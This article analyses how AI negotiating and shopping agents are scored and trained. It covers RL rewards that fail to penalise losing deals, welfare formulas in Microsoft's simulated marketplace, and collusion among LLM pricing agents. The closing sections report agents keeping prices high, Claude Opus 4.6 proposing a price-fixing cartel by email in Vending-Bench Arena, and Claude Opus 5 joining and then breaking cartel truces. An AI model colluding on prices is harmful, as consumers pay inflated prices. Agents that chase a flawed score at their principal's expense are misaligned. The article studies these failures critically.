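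In negotiations without gains, sellers accepted more losing deals than buyers did. The results point to one unusually forceful buyer, o3, more than to a weakness of sellers, though Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the seller's role is generally harder in these cases. The published rates imply that sellers accepted a loss in 55 of 5,000 such negotiations. Of those losses, 50 were with o3 and 5 came from the 4,000 negotiations with the other four buyers. GPT-4.1's 2.3% rate comes entirely from its negotiations with o3.

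They also describe the pattern as strong bargainers pressuring weak ones. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't fit this description well, because it kept the smallest share of any seller but sold to o3 at a loss only once in 200 cases. Getting a good price and refusing a bad one may be fairly separate abilities.

As a buyer, o3 missed about 40 of its 2,000 worthwhile deals and closed about 50 of the 1,000 that should not have happened. A single agreement rate across all 3,000 would have made it look almost perfect, at 67.0% against the ideal 66.7%.

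### Why a high opening price did not cost o3 its deals

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its reservation price on average, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It still had the highest agreement rate because it conceded the fastest, giving up 55% of its remaining margin per round.

A seller with a reservation price of $100 would, at o3's average figures, open at $304 and then ask for about $192, $141 and $119. At GPT-4.1's, it would open at $207 and then ask for $151, $125 and $112. By the fourth price the two are asking for nearly the same amount, so a buyer with a limit of $125 can trade with either. A buyer willing to pay $200 might accept $192 from o3, but GPT-4.1 would ask for at most $151 after its opening price. Economists call this price discrimination, which means charging each buyer according to what they will pay.

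As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest, ended its negotiations after the fewest rounds, and had the lowest agreement rate and surplus share. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that an accommodating buyer reveals what it is willing to pay before the seller has to probe for it.

These are correlations across five models, which differ in many ways besides their opening prices. As sellers, o3 and GPT-4.1 also differ in agreement rate by only 0.4 percentage points, or about 8 negotiations in 2,000. The results are good evidence that a seller can open high without losing deals if it then concedes quickly, but not that opening high produces more deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the more familiar trade-off. It conceded the slowest of the five sellers and kept 72.6% of the gains, but had the lowest agreement rate.

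### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

Bergemann and colleagues then tried to train two small open models to negotiate better: the 8-billion and 14-billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They first had a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiate with itself, and trained the Qwen models to imitate the transcripts one turn at a time.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model negotiates, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The opponent was always GPT-4.1, and the model in training was assigned at random to buy or sell. For each combination of item and reservation prices, the software ran eight negotiations and compared each score with the average of the eight:

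advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes behavior with a positive advantage more likely and behavior with a negative one less likely. The advantage depends only on score differences within a group, so if all eight negotiations earn the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 in 400 cases with gains from trade. Each cell lists the figures before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. The last column is surplus efficiency, the product of the other two.

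| Model and role | Agreement rate | Surplus share per agreed deal | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70.0% → 86.3% → 69.8% | 22.4% → 40.8% → 20.4% | 15.7% → 35.2% → 14.2% |
| 8B seller | 80.0% → 70.3% → 78.3% | 32.5% → 60.6% → 31.7% | 26.0% → 42.5% → 24.8% |
| 14B buyer | 97.3% → 71.8% → 95.5% | 23.3% → 44.8% → 22.0% | 22.7% → 32.1% → 21.0% |
| 14B seller | 97.3% → 49.3% → 99.0% | 39.4% → 58.0% → 40.2% | 38.3% → 28.6% → 39.8% |

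Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most cases and lowered the agreement rate, except for the 8B buyer, which had been so weak that it improved on both measures. Reinforcement learning then returned nearly every figure to its original level. Results against o3-mini, an OpenAI model not used in the training, followed the same pattern.

Whether the second stage helped depends on whose gains one counts. If every negotiation had a bargaining range of $100, the 14B buyer's negotiations after imitation would have produced an average total surplus of about $72, with $32 going to its principal and $40 to the seller. After reinforcement learning, the total would have been about $96, with only $21 going to the principal and about $75 to the seller. Agreement rate and total surplus both rose by a third, while the principal's gains fell by a third.

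### A reward with no penalty for losing money

The score in the second stage had four parts:

*R* = 0.5 × *R*<sub>parsing</sub> + 0.5 × *R*<sub>execution</sub> + 0.5 × *R*<sub>constraints</sub> + *R*<sub>utility</sub>

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The first rewards messages that contain valid commands, and the second rewards commands that run without errors. *R*<sub>constraints</sub> checks that the agent doesn't accept a deal worse than one it turned down earlier, or propose terms worse than ones its opponent already rejected. Despite its name, it doesn't check whether the agent respects its reservation price. *R*<sub>utility</sub> is the surplus share, or zero if the agents reach no deal or the deal loses the principal money.

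An agent that makes no technical errors and bargains consistently therefore scores 1.5 whether it walks away or ends up with a losing deal. If it makes a deal that keeps 5% of the gains, it scores 1.55. In a case without gains, four sensible refusals and four losing deals could all earn the same score, so the model would not learn to prefer refusing. Yet the same paper's formal definition of the game gives a losing deal a payoff of minus infinity.

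Bergemann and colleagues blame this design for both of their disappointing results. Because only closing a deal can raise the score, they think training pushed the models toward closing, which made them less selective and sometimes led them to violate their limits.

The explanation fits the 8B model's results in cases with nothing to gain. When the model was selling to GPT-4.1, imitation cut its rate of loss-making deals from 4.0% to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it back to 4.0%. Against o3-mini, the rate fell from 4.0% to 0.25% and then rose to 6.5%. But the 14B seller, trained with the same reward, never exceeded 0.25% at any stage, so the missing penalty cannot be the whole cause.

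It is less convincing as an explanation for the lost surplus. In cases with gains from trade, the average of *R*<sub>utility</sub> is approximately the surplus efficiency in the table's last column. A model that learned to maximize it would have accepted a smaller share only if extra agreements more than made up for the loss. That happened for the 14B seller, whose efficiency rose from 28.6% to 39.8%. Efficiency fell for the other three, so reinforcement learning left them worse at what the largest part of the reward measured. The reward alone also doesn't explain why the models ended up so close to their original figures, especially as the training included a penalty for drifting away from the imitation-trained version.

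Bergemann and colleagues report that the rate at which the model broke its limit fell from over 30% to under 5% during reinforcement learning. So the reward did provide some signal against breaking the limit, probably from negotiations where a deal could produce gains, since a deal within the limit scores more there than one beyond it. The 30% is hard to reconcile with their tests, in which the imitation-trained models broke their limits in at most 1.25% of negotiations.

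They propose three changes: an explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation price, a variety of training opponents, and a curriculum that teaches agents to respect their limits before it rewards surplus. With the penalty, an agent would score lower for making a losing deal than for refusing it, instead of scoring the same. The penalty would do little to stop agents from accepting a small share of the surplus in worthwhile deals, since a principal who gains $5 is still better off than one who gains nothing.

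Bergemann and colleagues call the training a pilot study, and it used one opponent, one algorithm and two model sizes. It shows that reinforcement learning with a plausible-looking reward can undo earlier gains, and the tests against o3-mini make it unlikely that this happens only against GPT-4.1. The study does not establish the cause, because they did not train a second version that differed only in its reward.

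### Other rewards, other results

Several later experiments bear on the diagnosis, although none repeats the original design. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with a reward that does penalize losses. With a budget *B*, a seller's cost *C* and an agreed price *P*, a deal scores

*R* = (*B* − *P*) ÷ |*B* − *C*|

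limited to between −1 and 1. The absolute value keeps the denominator positive when there are no gains from trade, so overpaying always gives a negative score. Walking away scores zero, and bidding over budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1.

After training, the buyer, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, had an agreement rate of 92%, up from 73%, and a surplus share of 0.84, up from 0.24. It bid over budget 0.10% of the time, down from 10.35%. In cases with no gains from trade, its average score rose during training from −0.438 toward zero, the score for walking away.

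So reinforcement learning does not have to give up surplus to reach agreement. The experiment doesn't show that the penalty caused the difference, because it also used a larger model, a different opponent and no imitation stage. The software prevented the seller from selling below cost, so the experiment also could not show whether the trained buyer would push sellers into losses, as o3 did.

The sellers still did much worse. Again assuming a bargaining range of $100 in each negotiation, the average total surplus rose from about $73 to $92, but the seller's part fell from about $56 to $15. In one example, a buyer with a budget of $56 wanted a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model paid the full $56 and the trained one paid $30, but the total surplus was $32.76 in both cases.

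The trained buyer also scored higher with fewer deals when it faced a tougher seller, GPT-5.4. It closed 75% of the possible deals and earned an average score of 0.41, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed 91% and scored 0.18.

The length of training may also matter. In a second experiment in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller with one item, three possible buyers and too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. A sale below cost scored −1, and no sale scored zero.

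In the first 12 training steps, the seller mostly learned to stop making offers below its cost. Between steps 12 and 30, its agreement rate rose from about 46% to 62%, but it still sold close to cost and didn't seek out the buyer with the highest budget. By step 72, it was keeping about 68% of the margin between its cost and the list price, and 97% of its sales went to the buyer with the highest budget. Someone who had stopped the experiment at step 30 might have concluded that reinforcement learning only teaches agents to close deals.

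The last change also increased total surplus. The highest budget exceeded the middle one by an average of 35% of the list price, so selling to the buyer with the highest budget instead of the middle one added that much to the gains from a deal. The agreement rate would have been the same with either buyer.

Bergemann and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning only up to step 58, so their models may have stopped in a similar middle phase. The comparison is loose, because the two studies' training steps are not equivalent, and the seller with three buyers never lost a surplus share it had gained.

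Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, rewarded closing even more directly. They trained sellers of four sizes from Google's Gemma 4 family to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms. A deal scored between 0 and 1 depending on how good it was for the seller, and failing to agree scored −0.3, so even the worst contract scored higher than no deal. After the standard training, the smallest model nevertheless closed slightly fewer deals, down from 93.9% to 90.9%, while its average score per deal rose from 0.469 to 0.496. This is the reverse of what Bergemann and colleagues found. The three larger models already closed almost every deal before training, so their agreement rates could hardly rise.

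After the standard training, the two largest sellers gained mostly at the buyers' expense. The buyers' losses equaled 88% of the seller's gain for the 12-billion-parameter model and 93% for the 31-billion one, and the two sides' combined payoff did not measurably change. Training with larger updates reduced these figures to 55% and 48%, and the combined payoff rose a little. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once. They measured each side's payoff on its own scale from worst to best contract, so the combined payoff is not a sum of money.

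## Adding up buyers' payoffs in a simulated marketplace

An agent can also fail its principal without haggling, by paying a normal price for the wrong thing. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace tests for this. Agents for up to 100 customers shop among up to 300 businesses, and Bansal and colleagues judge the outcome by the customers' combined payoff. They focus on customers because the customers' agents search, choose and pay, while the businesses' agents only respond.

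### From request to payment

Software generates all the customers and businesses. The businesses sell Mexican food in one market and home-improvement services in the other. Each market has a small version with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and a larger one with 100 customers and 300 businesses.

Every customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. A sample customer, Alice Babel, asks for a crispy flautas plate at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The software generates several restaurants for each request. They all sell the items the customer wants and some others, at random prices, but only some have the amenities. For contractors, the items are services and the amenities are attributes such as a background-checked crew.

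A search returns only the names and descriptions of businesses, so Alice's agent has to learn about prices and seating from the businesses' messages and order proposals. Its instructions are to find a business that meets every requirement at the lowest price, and they include the average price of the items she wants.

### The payoff from one order

Each completed order gives the customer a payoff of

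*V* × *F* − *P*

Here *V* is the dollar value to the customer of getting everything they asked for. *F*, for fit, is 1 if the order includes every requested item and the business has every requested amenity, and 0 otherwise. *P* is the price. Bansal and colleagues set *V* at twice the average price of the items, so that a fitting order at the average price gives the customer as much as it gives the restaurant. They measure consumer welfare by summing these payoffs over all completed transactions.

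Suppose a customer pays $10 for an order that is worth $20 to them if it meets their needs. If it does, the customer gains $10 and the restaurant takes in $10. If the restaurant turns out to lack the outdoor seating the customer wanted, the customer loses $10 and the restaurant still takes in $10.

The simulation has no production costs, so a restaurant's revenue is also its profit. Adding the two sides gives

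(*V* × *F* − *P*) + *P* = *V* × *F*

which is $20 for the order that fits and zero for the one that doesn't. By this total, a useless order is no worse than no order at all. Deal count and transaction value go up by exactly as much as they would for a good order.

The table shows a market of ten such customers. In both versions, eight of them get orders that fit. The other two either buy nothing or pay for orders that don't fit.

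| Measure | Two customers buy nothing | Two customers buy useless orders |
|---|---|---|
| Deal count | 8 | 10 |
| Transaction value | $80 | $100 |
| Customers' payoffs plus restaurants' revenue | $160 | $160 |
| Consumer welfare | $80 | $60 |
| Total surplus if each order costs $6 to make | $112 | $100 |

Of the first four measures, only consumer welfare gets worse. It includes the customers' payments but not the matching revenue, so nothing offsets the $10 that each of the two customers wasted.

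The last row shows that total surplus would also fall if the simulation included costs. A useless order that costs $6 to make lowers it by $6, since the customer loses $10 and the restaurant makes a $4 profit. The combined total is zero only because the simulation leaves out costs.

### Sellers' costs and differences in quality

Without sellers' costs, nobody can calculate the gains from trade in this market or its allocative efficiency. Consumer welfare can also be higher at a restaurant where total surplus is lower. Suppose two restaurants can fill the order, which is worth $20 to the customer. One charges $8 and has costs of $7, and the other charges $12 and has costs of $4. The customer gains $12 at the first and $8 at the second, but total surplus is $13 at the first and $16 at the second. In real markets, this conflict is less common because low prices often reflect low costs. In the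 simulation, prices are random and costs don't exist, so nobody can tell from the customers' total whether the conflict occurs.

For the same reason, a drop in consumer welfare can reflect either a transfer to restaurants or a loss of value. If an agent pays $12 for an order that fits when it could have paid $8, its principal loses $4 and a restaurant gains $4. If it pays $8 for an order that doesn't fit, its principal loses the $20 of value, and no restaurant gains anything from the mistake. The published totals combine both kinds of loss.

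The all-or-nothing fit is another simplification. A customer who wanted flautas and live music would still get some value from the flautas alone, but the formula assigns them none. This simplification does give every request a clear right answer, which more realistic shopping tasks often lack.

In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 language models chose among real New York hotels. Given a choice between a three-star hotel at $148 with a review score of 8.0 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2, GPT-5.4 took the cheaper room and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini took the more expensive one. Over the same set of two-hotel choices, GPT-5.4 spent an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini spent $393. The request does not specify how much the traveler cares about quality, so we can't tell whether the extra $146 was wasted, and we can't add up the travelers' payoffs. Bansal and colleagues can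 add up payoffs because they decided in advance what each order was worth.

They describe their setup as a starting point and encourage other researchers to develop richer measures of welfare.

### Paying for the same thing twice

Consumer welfare is a sum over transactions, and the paper mentions no rule that a customer's value counts only once. Under the published formula, a second order that fits the customer's request adds the full value again. The table applies this formula to a customer who wants one dinner, values it at $20 and can buy it for $10. The last column instead counts the value at most once and subtracts everything the customer paid.

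| Orders the agent pays for | Deal count | Transaction value | Payoff by the published formula | Payoff if the value counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that fits | 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| One that fits and one that doesn't | 2 | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Two that fit | 2 | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Three that fit | 3 | $30 | $30 | −$10 |

Someone who needs one dinner, or one repair to a roof, gets nothing from the second purchase. The formula nevertheless counts a duplicate order as a gain of $10, the same as serving another customer. An agent that bought every dinner twice could exceed the supposed optimum, which assumes one order per request. Anyone who trained agents to maximize this sum would be rewarding duplicate purchases. The correction is simple:

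customer's payoff = *V* × (1 if any order fits, otherwise 0) − everything the customer paid

Qwen3-14B, a small open model, performed poorly in every version of the marketplace, and Bansal and colleagues read seven of its runs to find out why. In some runs it stopped before paying for anything. In others it criticized its own mistakes while making them, or bought too much without any criteria for choosing. Each of those excess purchases would have raised its score if welfare were measured by the number of deals.

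The double credit probably did not distort the published rankings much. Qwen3-14B ranked near the bottom anyway, and purchases made without any criteria would often not fit the buyer's needs. The formula correctly subtracts the full price of those purchases. The problem would be more serious with a competent agent that found the right restaurant and then paid it twice, for example because it lost track of its first payment.

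### Four baselines

A total of $1,500 in consumer welfare is hard to interpret alone, so Bansal and colleagues compare the agents' results with those of four simple methods for choosing a business. All four are limited to businesses that sell the items the customer wants, and they differ in what other information they use.

The payoffs in the table are for a made-up market. Each order is worth $20 and costs $10 on average, and half of the restaurants with the right items also have the right amenities. The cheapest restaurant with the right items charges $8, and the cheapest one that also has the amenities charges $9. Amenities and prices are unrelated.

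| Baseline | Information used | Average payoff in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice with matching items | Menus | $0 |
| Cheapest with matching items | Menus and prices | $2 |
| Random choice with matching items and amenities | Menus and amenities | $10 |
| Optimum | Menus, prices and amenities | $11 |

Random choice with matching items measures a customer's gain from using the menus alone. In the example, half the orders fit, so the average payoff is 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0. Choosing the cheapest restaurant adds price comparison, which is worth $2 here. Choosing at random among restaurants with the right amenities measures the benefit of asking about amenities without comparing prices, which is $10 here. The optimum does both and is the most customers could gain from one order each.

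An agent that beats the cheapest-price baseline must therefore have learned something useful about amenities, most likely by asking. To beat the baseline that picks randomly among fitting restaurants, an agent usually has to find restaurants with both the right amenities and good prices.

The gaps between the baselines depend on valuing a complete purchase at twice the average price. If getting everything were worth five times the average price, or $50 in the example, random choice with matching items would earn 0.5 × 50 − 10 = $15, which is 37% of the new optimum of $41. With the published factor of two, it earns nothing. Careless buying looks much less harmful when the occasional success is worth more, so a model's score of, say, 80% of the optimum depends partly on this factor.

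### Good search and ordinary search

The researchers ran the agents with two kinds of search. Perfect search gives a customer's agent the three businesses that best match the request, so the agent only needs to ask about the details and choose. With lexical search, the agent writes its own query and receives pages of ten results based on menu items, and many of the results may be irrelevant. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

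With perfect search, the best models came close to the optimum and did better than choosing at random among restaurants that fit the request. Every published list of near-optimal models includes GPT-4.1. The paper also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Bansal and colleagues' summary on Microsoft's website names GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Consumer welfare dropped with ordinary search. The six proprietary models still beat the first two baselines, but not the one that chose randomly among fitting restaurants. An agent that always bought a fitting order at an average price would have matched that baseline. The shortfall suggests that some customers received orders that didn't fit or no order at all, although overpaying may also have contributed.

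The results for open models varied. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b did better than GPT-4o in the restaurant market with both kinds of search. Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than Qwen3-14B but newer, did well with perfect search and much worse when the search results included irrelevant ones.

### More results, lower payoffs

In another experiment, the researchers varied the number of search results an agent received from 3 to 100. The table gives approximate consumer welfare in the restaurant market with 100 customers, where the optimum was about $2,200. The percentages for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 come from the paper and differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded dollar amounts. The other two percentages are calculated from the rounded amounts.

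| Model | 3 results | 100 results | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | $2,000 | $1,100 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | about 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | about 21% |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | 4.3% |

The website summary gives two figures for GPT-5 with 100 results, $1,400 and $1,100, and only $1,100 is consistent with the 44% in the paper.

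The ranking changes along with the totals. GPT-4o rises from last of the five with 3 results to second with 100. GPT-5 drops from first to fourth, though the researchers stress that they ran it with minimal reasoning, so its results may not reflect what the model could do.

Extra options cannot hurt a buyer who is free to ignore them, so these losses measure the agents' mistakes rather than a worse market. Bansal and colleagues call this effect a paradox of choice and suggest that it comes from both the agents' limits and the simulation's design. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses has more text to keep track of and is more likely to receive a bad proposal early. If it tends to accept early proposals, it ends up with worse orders. Bansal and colleagues also observed that Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted.

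As the number of results grew, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from about 5 messages per customer to more than 110, but its customers' combined payoff still fell by about a fifth. Most of the other models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they were shown.

Sonnet 4's decline also shows that very different outcomes can produce the same sum of payoffs. An optimum of $22 per customer implies an average order price of very roughly $20, and therefore a value of about $40. Replacing a fitting order with a useless one at the same price lowers a customer's payoff from $20 to −$20, while buying nothing lowers it to zero. The loss of $1,200 could therefore come from about 30 customers who paid for useless orders or from about 60 who got no order. If everyone bought something at first, the useless orders would leave the deal count at 100 and the restaurants' revenue unchanged, whereas the missing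 orders would cut the count to 40 and revenue by more than half. A designer trying to fix the problem would need to know which had happened, and could find out from the share of orders that fit and the share of customers who bought anything.

### Accepting the first proposal

The researchers also tested whether the order of options affects what agents buy by varying the position of three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, but Qwen3-4B chose the business listed third 57.1% of the time in the restaurant market and 66.7% in the contractor market.

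The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Every model that completed purchases favored the first proposal. GPT-4o accepted it 100% of the time in some tests, Sonnet 4.5 93.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7%. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference, in the contractor market, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond quickly. The size of the advantage is less certain than its existence. The published rates are all close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests each is based on about 15 purchases. If so, a ratio of 14 to 1 would depend on a single customer who took the third proposal.

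Taking the first proposal hurts customers only if the proposals differ. If three fitting proposals at $8, $10 and $12 arrive in random order, an agent that takes the first pays $10 on average, while one that waits for all three and picks the cheapest pays $8. On average, consumer welfare is $2 lower per order, and the restaurants receive $2 more. The formula also leaves out the time spent waiting, though a hungry customer might reasonably accept an adequate offer rather than wait.

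The larger concern is how businesses would respond. If agents buy from whoever answers first, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from lowering its prices or improving its food. The experiments could not measure this response, because the businesses did not learn or adjust their prices from one purchase to the next.

### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and several generations have followed. More recent tests cover some of the same behavior in other settings.

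Kireyev showed each pair of hotels in both orders to check whether a model was responding to the hotels or to their positions. Five of the 28 models chose the first hotel at least 88% of the time, regardless of which hotel it was. All five were open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the other 23 responded more to the hotels' features. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra a seller can charge when a marketing cue makes its product more attractive to an AI shopper, also found a strong bias toward options that come first. Both tests presented the options together, so an agent that showed no order bias in them might still buy before a second proposal arrives.

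Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* has a purpose closer to the marketplace's, but it involves only one buyer and one seller, who bargain over the price of one product for up to ten rounds. The buyer was GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and the seller was always Gemini 3 Flash. The seller's opening price was above the buyer's reservation price, so a buyer that accepted it would lose money.

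Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, but the buyers' average surplus share was at or near zero for all four models. If 100 such negotiations each had a bargaining range of $40 and ended in a deal within it, total surplus would be $4,000, but the buyers' combined payoff would be close to zero. The average can't distinguish buyers who broke even from buyers who lost money, because a price above the buyer's limit also scores zero.

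Instructions to push for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's share by 0.12, or $4.80 of a $40 range, and had almost no effect on GPT-4.1.

Microsoft also compared each of the buyer's moves with the one prescribed by a simple rule for competent bargaining. GPT-4.1 mostly departed from the rule and got a poor price in 95% of its negotiations. The three newer models followed the rule at least half the time in about 90% of theirs, but still got poor prices. They made counteroffers and gathered information instead of just taking the first offer, but their principals gained hardly more than GPT-4.1's.

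This is much worse than in the experiments of Bergemann and colleagues, where the seller also named the first price but older models kept 24% to 47% of the gains as buyers. The two tests used different sellers, instructions and price ranges. With differences this large, a buyer's share in one simulation is weak evidence of what the same model would gain for its principal in another.

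## Price-fixing and the division of a fixed surplus

Buyers can lose out across a whole market, as well as in single negotiations, if all the sellers raise their prices. As long as everyone still buys, the number of deals and the total surplus stay the same.

In a simple case, 100 buyers each want one item that they value at $10 and that costs the sellers $4 to supply. At first the sellers compete and charge $5. Then they form a cartel, agreeing on prices instead of competing, and charge $9.

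| Measure | Price of $5 | Price of $9 |
|---|---|---|
| Deal count | 100 | 100 |
| Transaction value | $500 | $900 |
| Buyers' surplus | $500 | $100 |
| Sellers' profit | $100 | $500 |
| Total surplus | $600 | $600 |
| Allocative efficiency | 100% | 100% |

The cartel moves $400 from buyers to sellers. Every deal is still individually rational, since each buyer gains $1. The price rise fails the Kaldor-Hicks test because compensating the buyers would use up the sellers' entire gain. A return to $5 would also fail the test.

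A researcher who scored this market by the selling agents' combined payoffs would record a fivefold improvement, and training agents on that score would teach them to form cartels.

A score that rewards even splits can still fail to show which side gained more. The GlobalScore from *From Chats to Markets* would give a first-round deal about 64 points at either price, because one side keeps five sixths of the gains in both cases and the formula gives the same result whichever side it is.

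### When higher prices drive buyers away

Price rises usually cost sellers some customers. If buyers want 10 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars, and each unit costs $2 to supply, then

buyers' surplus = (10 − *p*)² ÷ 2

sellers' profit = (*p* − 2) × (10 − *p*)

total surplus = 32 − (*p* − 2)² ÷ 2

| Price | Units sold | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' profit | Total surplus | Allocative efficiency |
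|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 8 | $32.00 | $0 | $32.00 | 100% |
| $3 | 7 | $24.50 | $7 | $31.50 | 98% |
| $4 | 6 | $18.00 | $12 | $30.00 | 94% |
| $5 | 5 | $12.50 | $15 | $27.50 | 86% |
| $6 | 4 | $8.00 | $16 | $24.00 | 75% |

Profit is highest at $6, the price that a monopolist or a perfectly disciplined cartel would choose. At that price, buyers lose three quarters of their surplus, but total surplus falls by only a quarter. A market can therefore be 75% efficient even under full monopoly pricing. The figure is the same whenever demand is a straight line and every unit costs the same to supply.

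Small overcharges barely reduce total surplus, because the loss grows with the square of the overcharge. Raising the price one dollar above cost reduces buyers' surplus by $7.50 but total surplus by only $0.50. The number of units sold is a more sensitive warning here, as it falls by half when the price rises from $2 to $6. Over the same range, transaction value rises from $16 to $24.

Price discrimination, which o3 practiced to some degree as a seller, could leave buyers even worse off without reducing efficiency. If a seller charged each buyer their reservation price, it would sell all eight units and allocative efficiency would be 100%, but the seller would keep the whole $32 and the buyers would gain nothing.

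### One model, two price levels

Research on price collusion among language-model agents goes back to 2024, when Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The agents could see each other's past prices and kept their own above the competitive level. Economists had already found this behavior in simpler learning programs.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Technical University of Munich, October 2026) repeats and varies the 2024 setup. In its simplest market, two firms sell identical goods that cost 0.10 per unit. Consumers buy 1,000 units per period from the cheaper firm, as long as its price is no higher than 0.36. If the prices are equal, the firms split the sales. Total surplus is always 1,000 × (0.36 − 0.10) = 260 per period.

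The team deployed the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, in two ways. The raw-history agents, which follow the 2024 design, set a price every period after reading a record of up to 100 past periods, including the rival's prices. The summary agents see only how well each of their own prices has performed. They assign probabilities to 21 possible prices, and the software uses those probabilities to draw a price in each of the next 25 or 50 periods.

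The table shows the results, with surplus and profit calculated from the average prices.

| Market | Average price | Consumers' surplus | Firms' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price equal to cost | 0.100 | 260 | 0 | 260 |
| Two summary agents | 0.113 | 247 | 13 | 260 |
| Two raw-history agents | 0.322 | 38 | 222 | 260 |
| Four raw-history agents (one run) | 0.360 | 0 | 260 | 260 |

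Consumers kept 95% of the surplus with one kind of agent and 15% with the other. The summary agents that updated every 50 periods had the same profit-oriented instructions as the raw-history agents, so those instructions can't explain the difference.

The raw-history agents could not send messages and were instructed to set prices independently. In their written plans, they often reasoned that if they undercut the rival now, it would cut its own price later. The team avoids the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but consumers pay the same high prices whether or not the agents agreed on them.

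The firms' combined profit also does not measure how evenly they divide it. In two single runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, prices stayed at or near the maximum, but the two firms split the profit equally in one run and one firm took 96% of it in the other.

### A market where total surplus does respond

The Munich team also tested a market in which the two firms' products differ and consumers buy less when prices rise. The competitive benchmark is the pair of prices at which neither firm could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. Each row for the agents averages five runs. Because of rounding, some totals differ slightly from the sum of their parts.

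| Market | Consumers' surplus | Firms' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 71.5 | 44.6 | 116.1 |
| Raw history, rival's prices visible | 33.7 | 67.4 | 101.1 |
| Raw history, rival's prices hidden | 49.6 | 59.4 | 109.0 |
| Summaries, rival's prices hidden | 59.2 | 54.1 | 113.2 |
| Same, plus probabilities and updates every 50 periods | 66.1 | 49.0 | 115.1 |
| Joint monopoly | 32.7 | 67.5 | 100.2 |

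Consumers lost 37.8 per period with the raw-history agents compared with the benchmark, more than half of their surplus. The firms gained 22.8 of this, and the other 15.0 went to no one because consumers bought less, so total surplus fell by only 13%.

Changing what the agents could see raised consumers' surplus from 33.7 to 59.2. The surplus rose further to 66.1 after the team also changed how the agents expressed their prices and how often they updated them.

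These differences look smaller when measured by allocative efficiency. By the study's demand formula, total surplus would be about 117.6 if prices equaled cost. The raw-history agents reach 86% of that, joint monopoly 85%, and the competitive benchmark 99%. A perfect cartel and competition are therefore only about 14 percentage points apart, and the agents' 86% could look like a good result even though it is close to the cartel's.

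Hiding rivals' prices doesn't reliably protect consumers. When this was the only change, some runs ended near the competitive price and others near the monopoly price. Another test, in the market with identical goods, paired a raw-history agent with an agent that relied on summaries but updated every period. Consumers kept 2% of the surplus when the second agent could see its rival's prices and 39% when it could not, with one run of each. When it could not see those prices, the second agent still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because its rival was charging them too.

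### Vending-machine cartels

Agents that can write to each other sometimes propose price-fixing outright. The best-known cases come from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents by having them run small businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location, where they share a pool of customers. The agents can email one another and trade goods, and each one's score depends only on its own profit.

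Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the model's emails to a competitor, an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. In it, Claude proposes charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, on the grounds that low prices reduce everyone's profits. The agents were told to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited collusion.

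An agent's bank balance does not go down when customers overpay, so a successful cartel raises the score of every member. Scoring agents individually also rewards them for cheating each other. If two sellers in the first example both charge $9, each sells to 50 buyers and earns $250. If one drops its price to $8.90, it sells to all 100 and earns $490. An agent therefore does best by persuading its rival to charge $9 and then undercutting it.

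Claude Opus 5 behaved similarly in a later round. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it proposed or joined price-fixing schemes and then broke 11 truces, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one.

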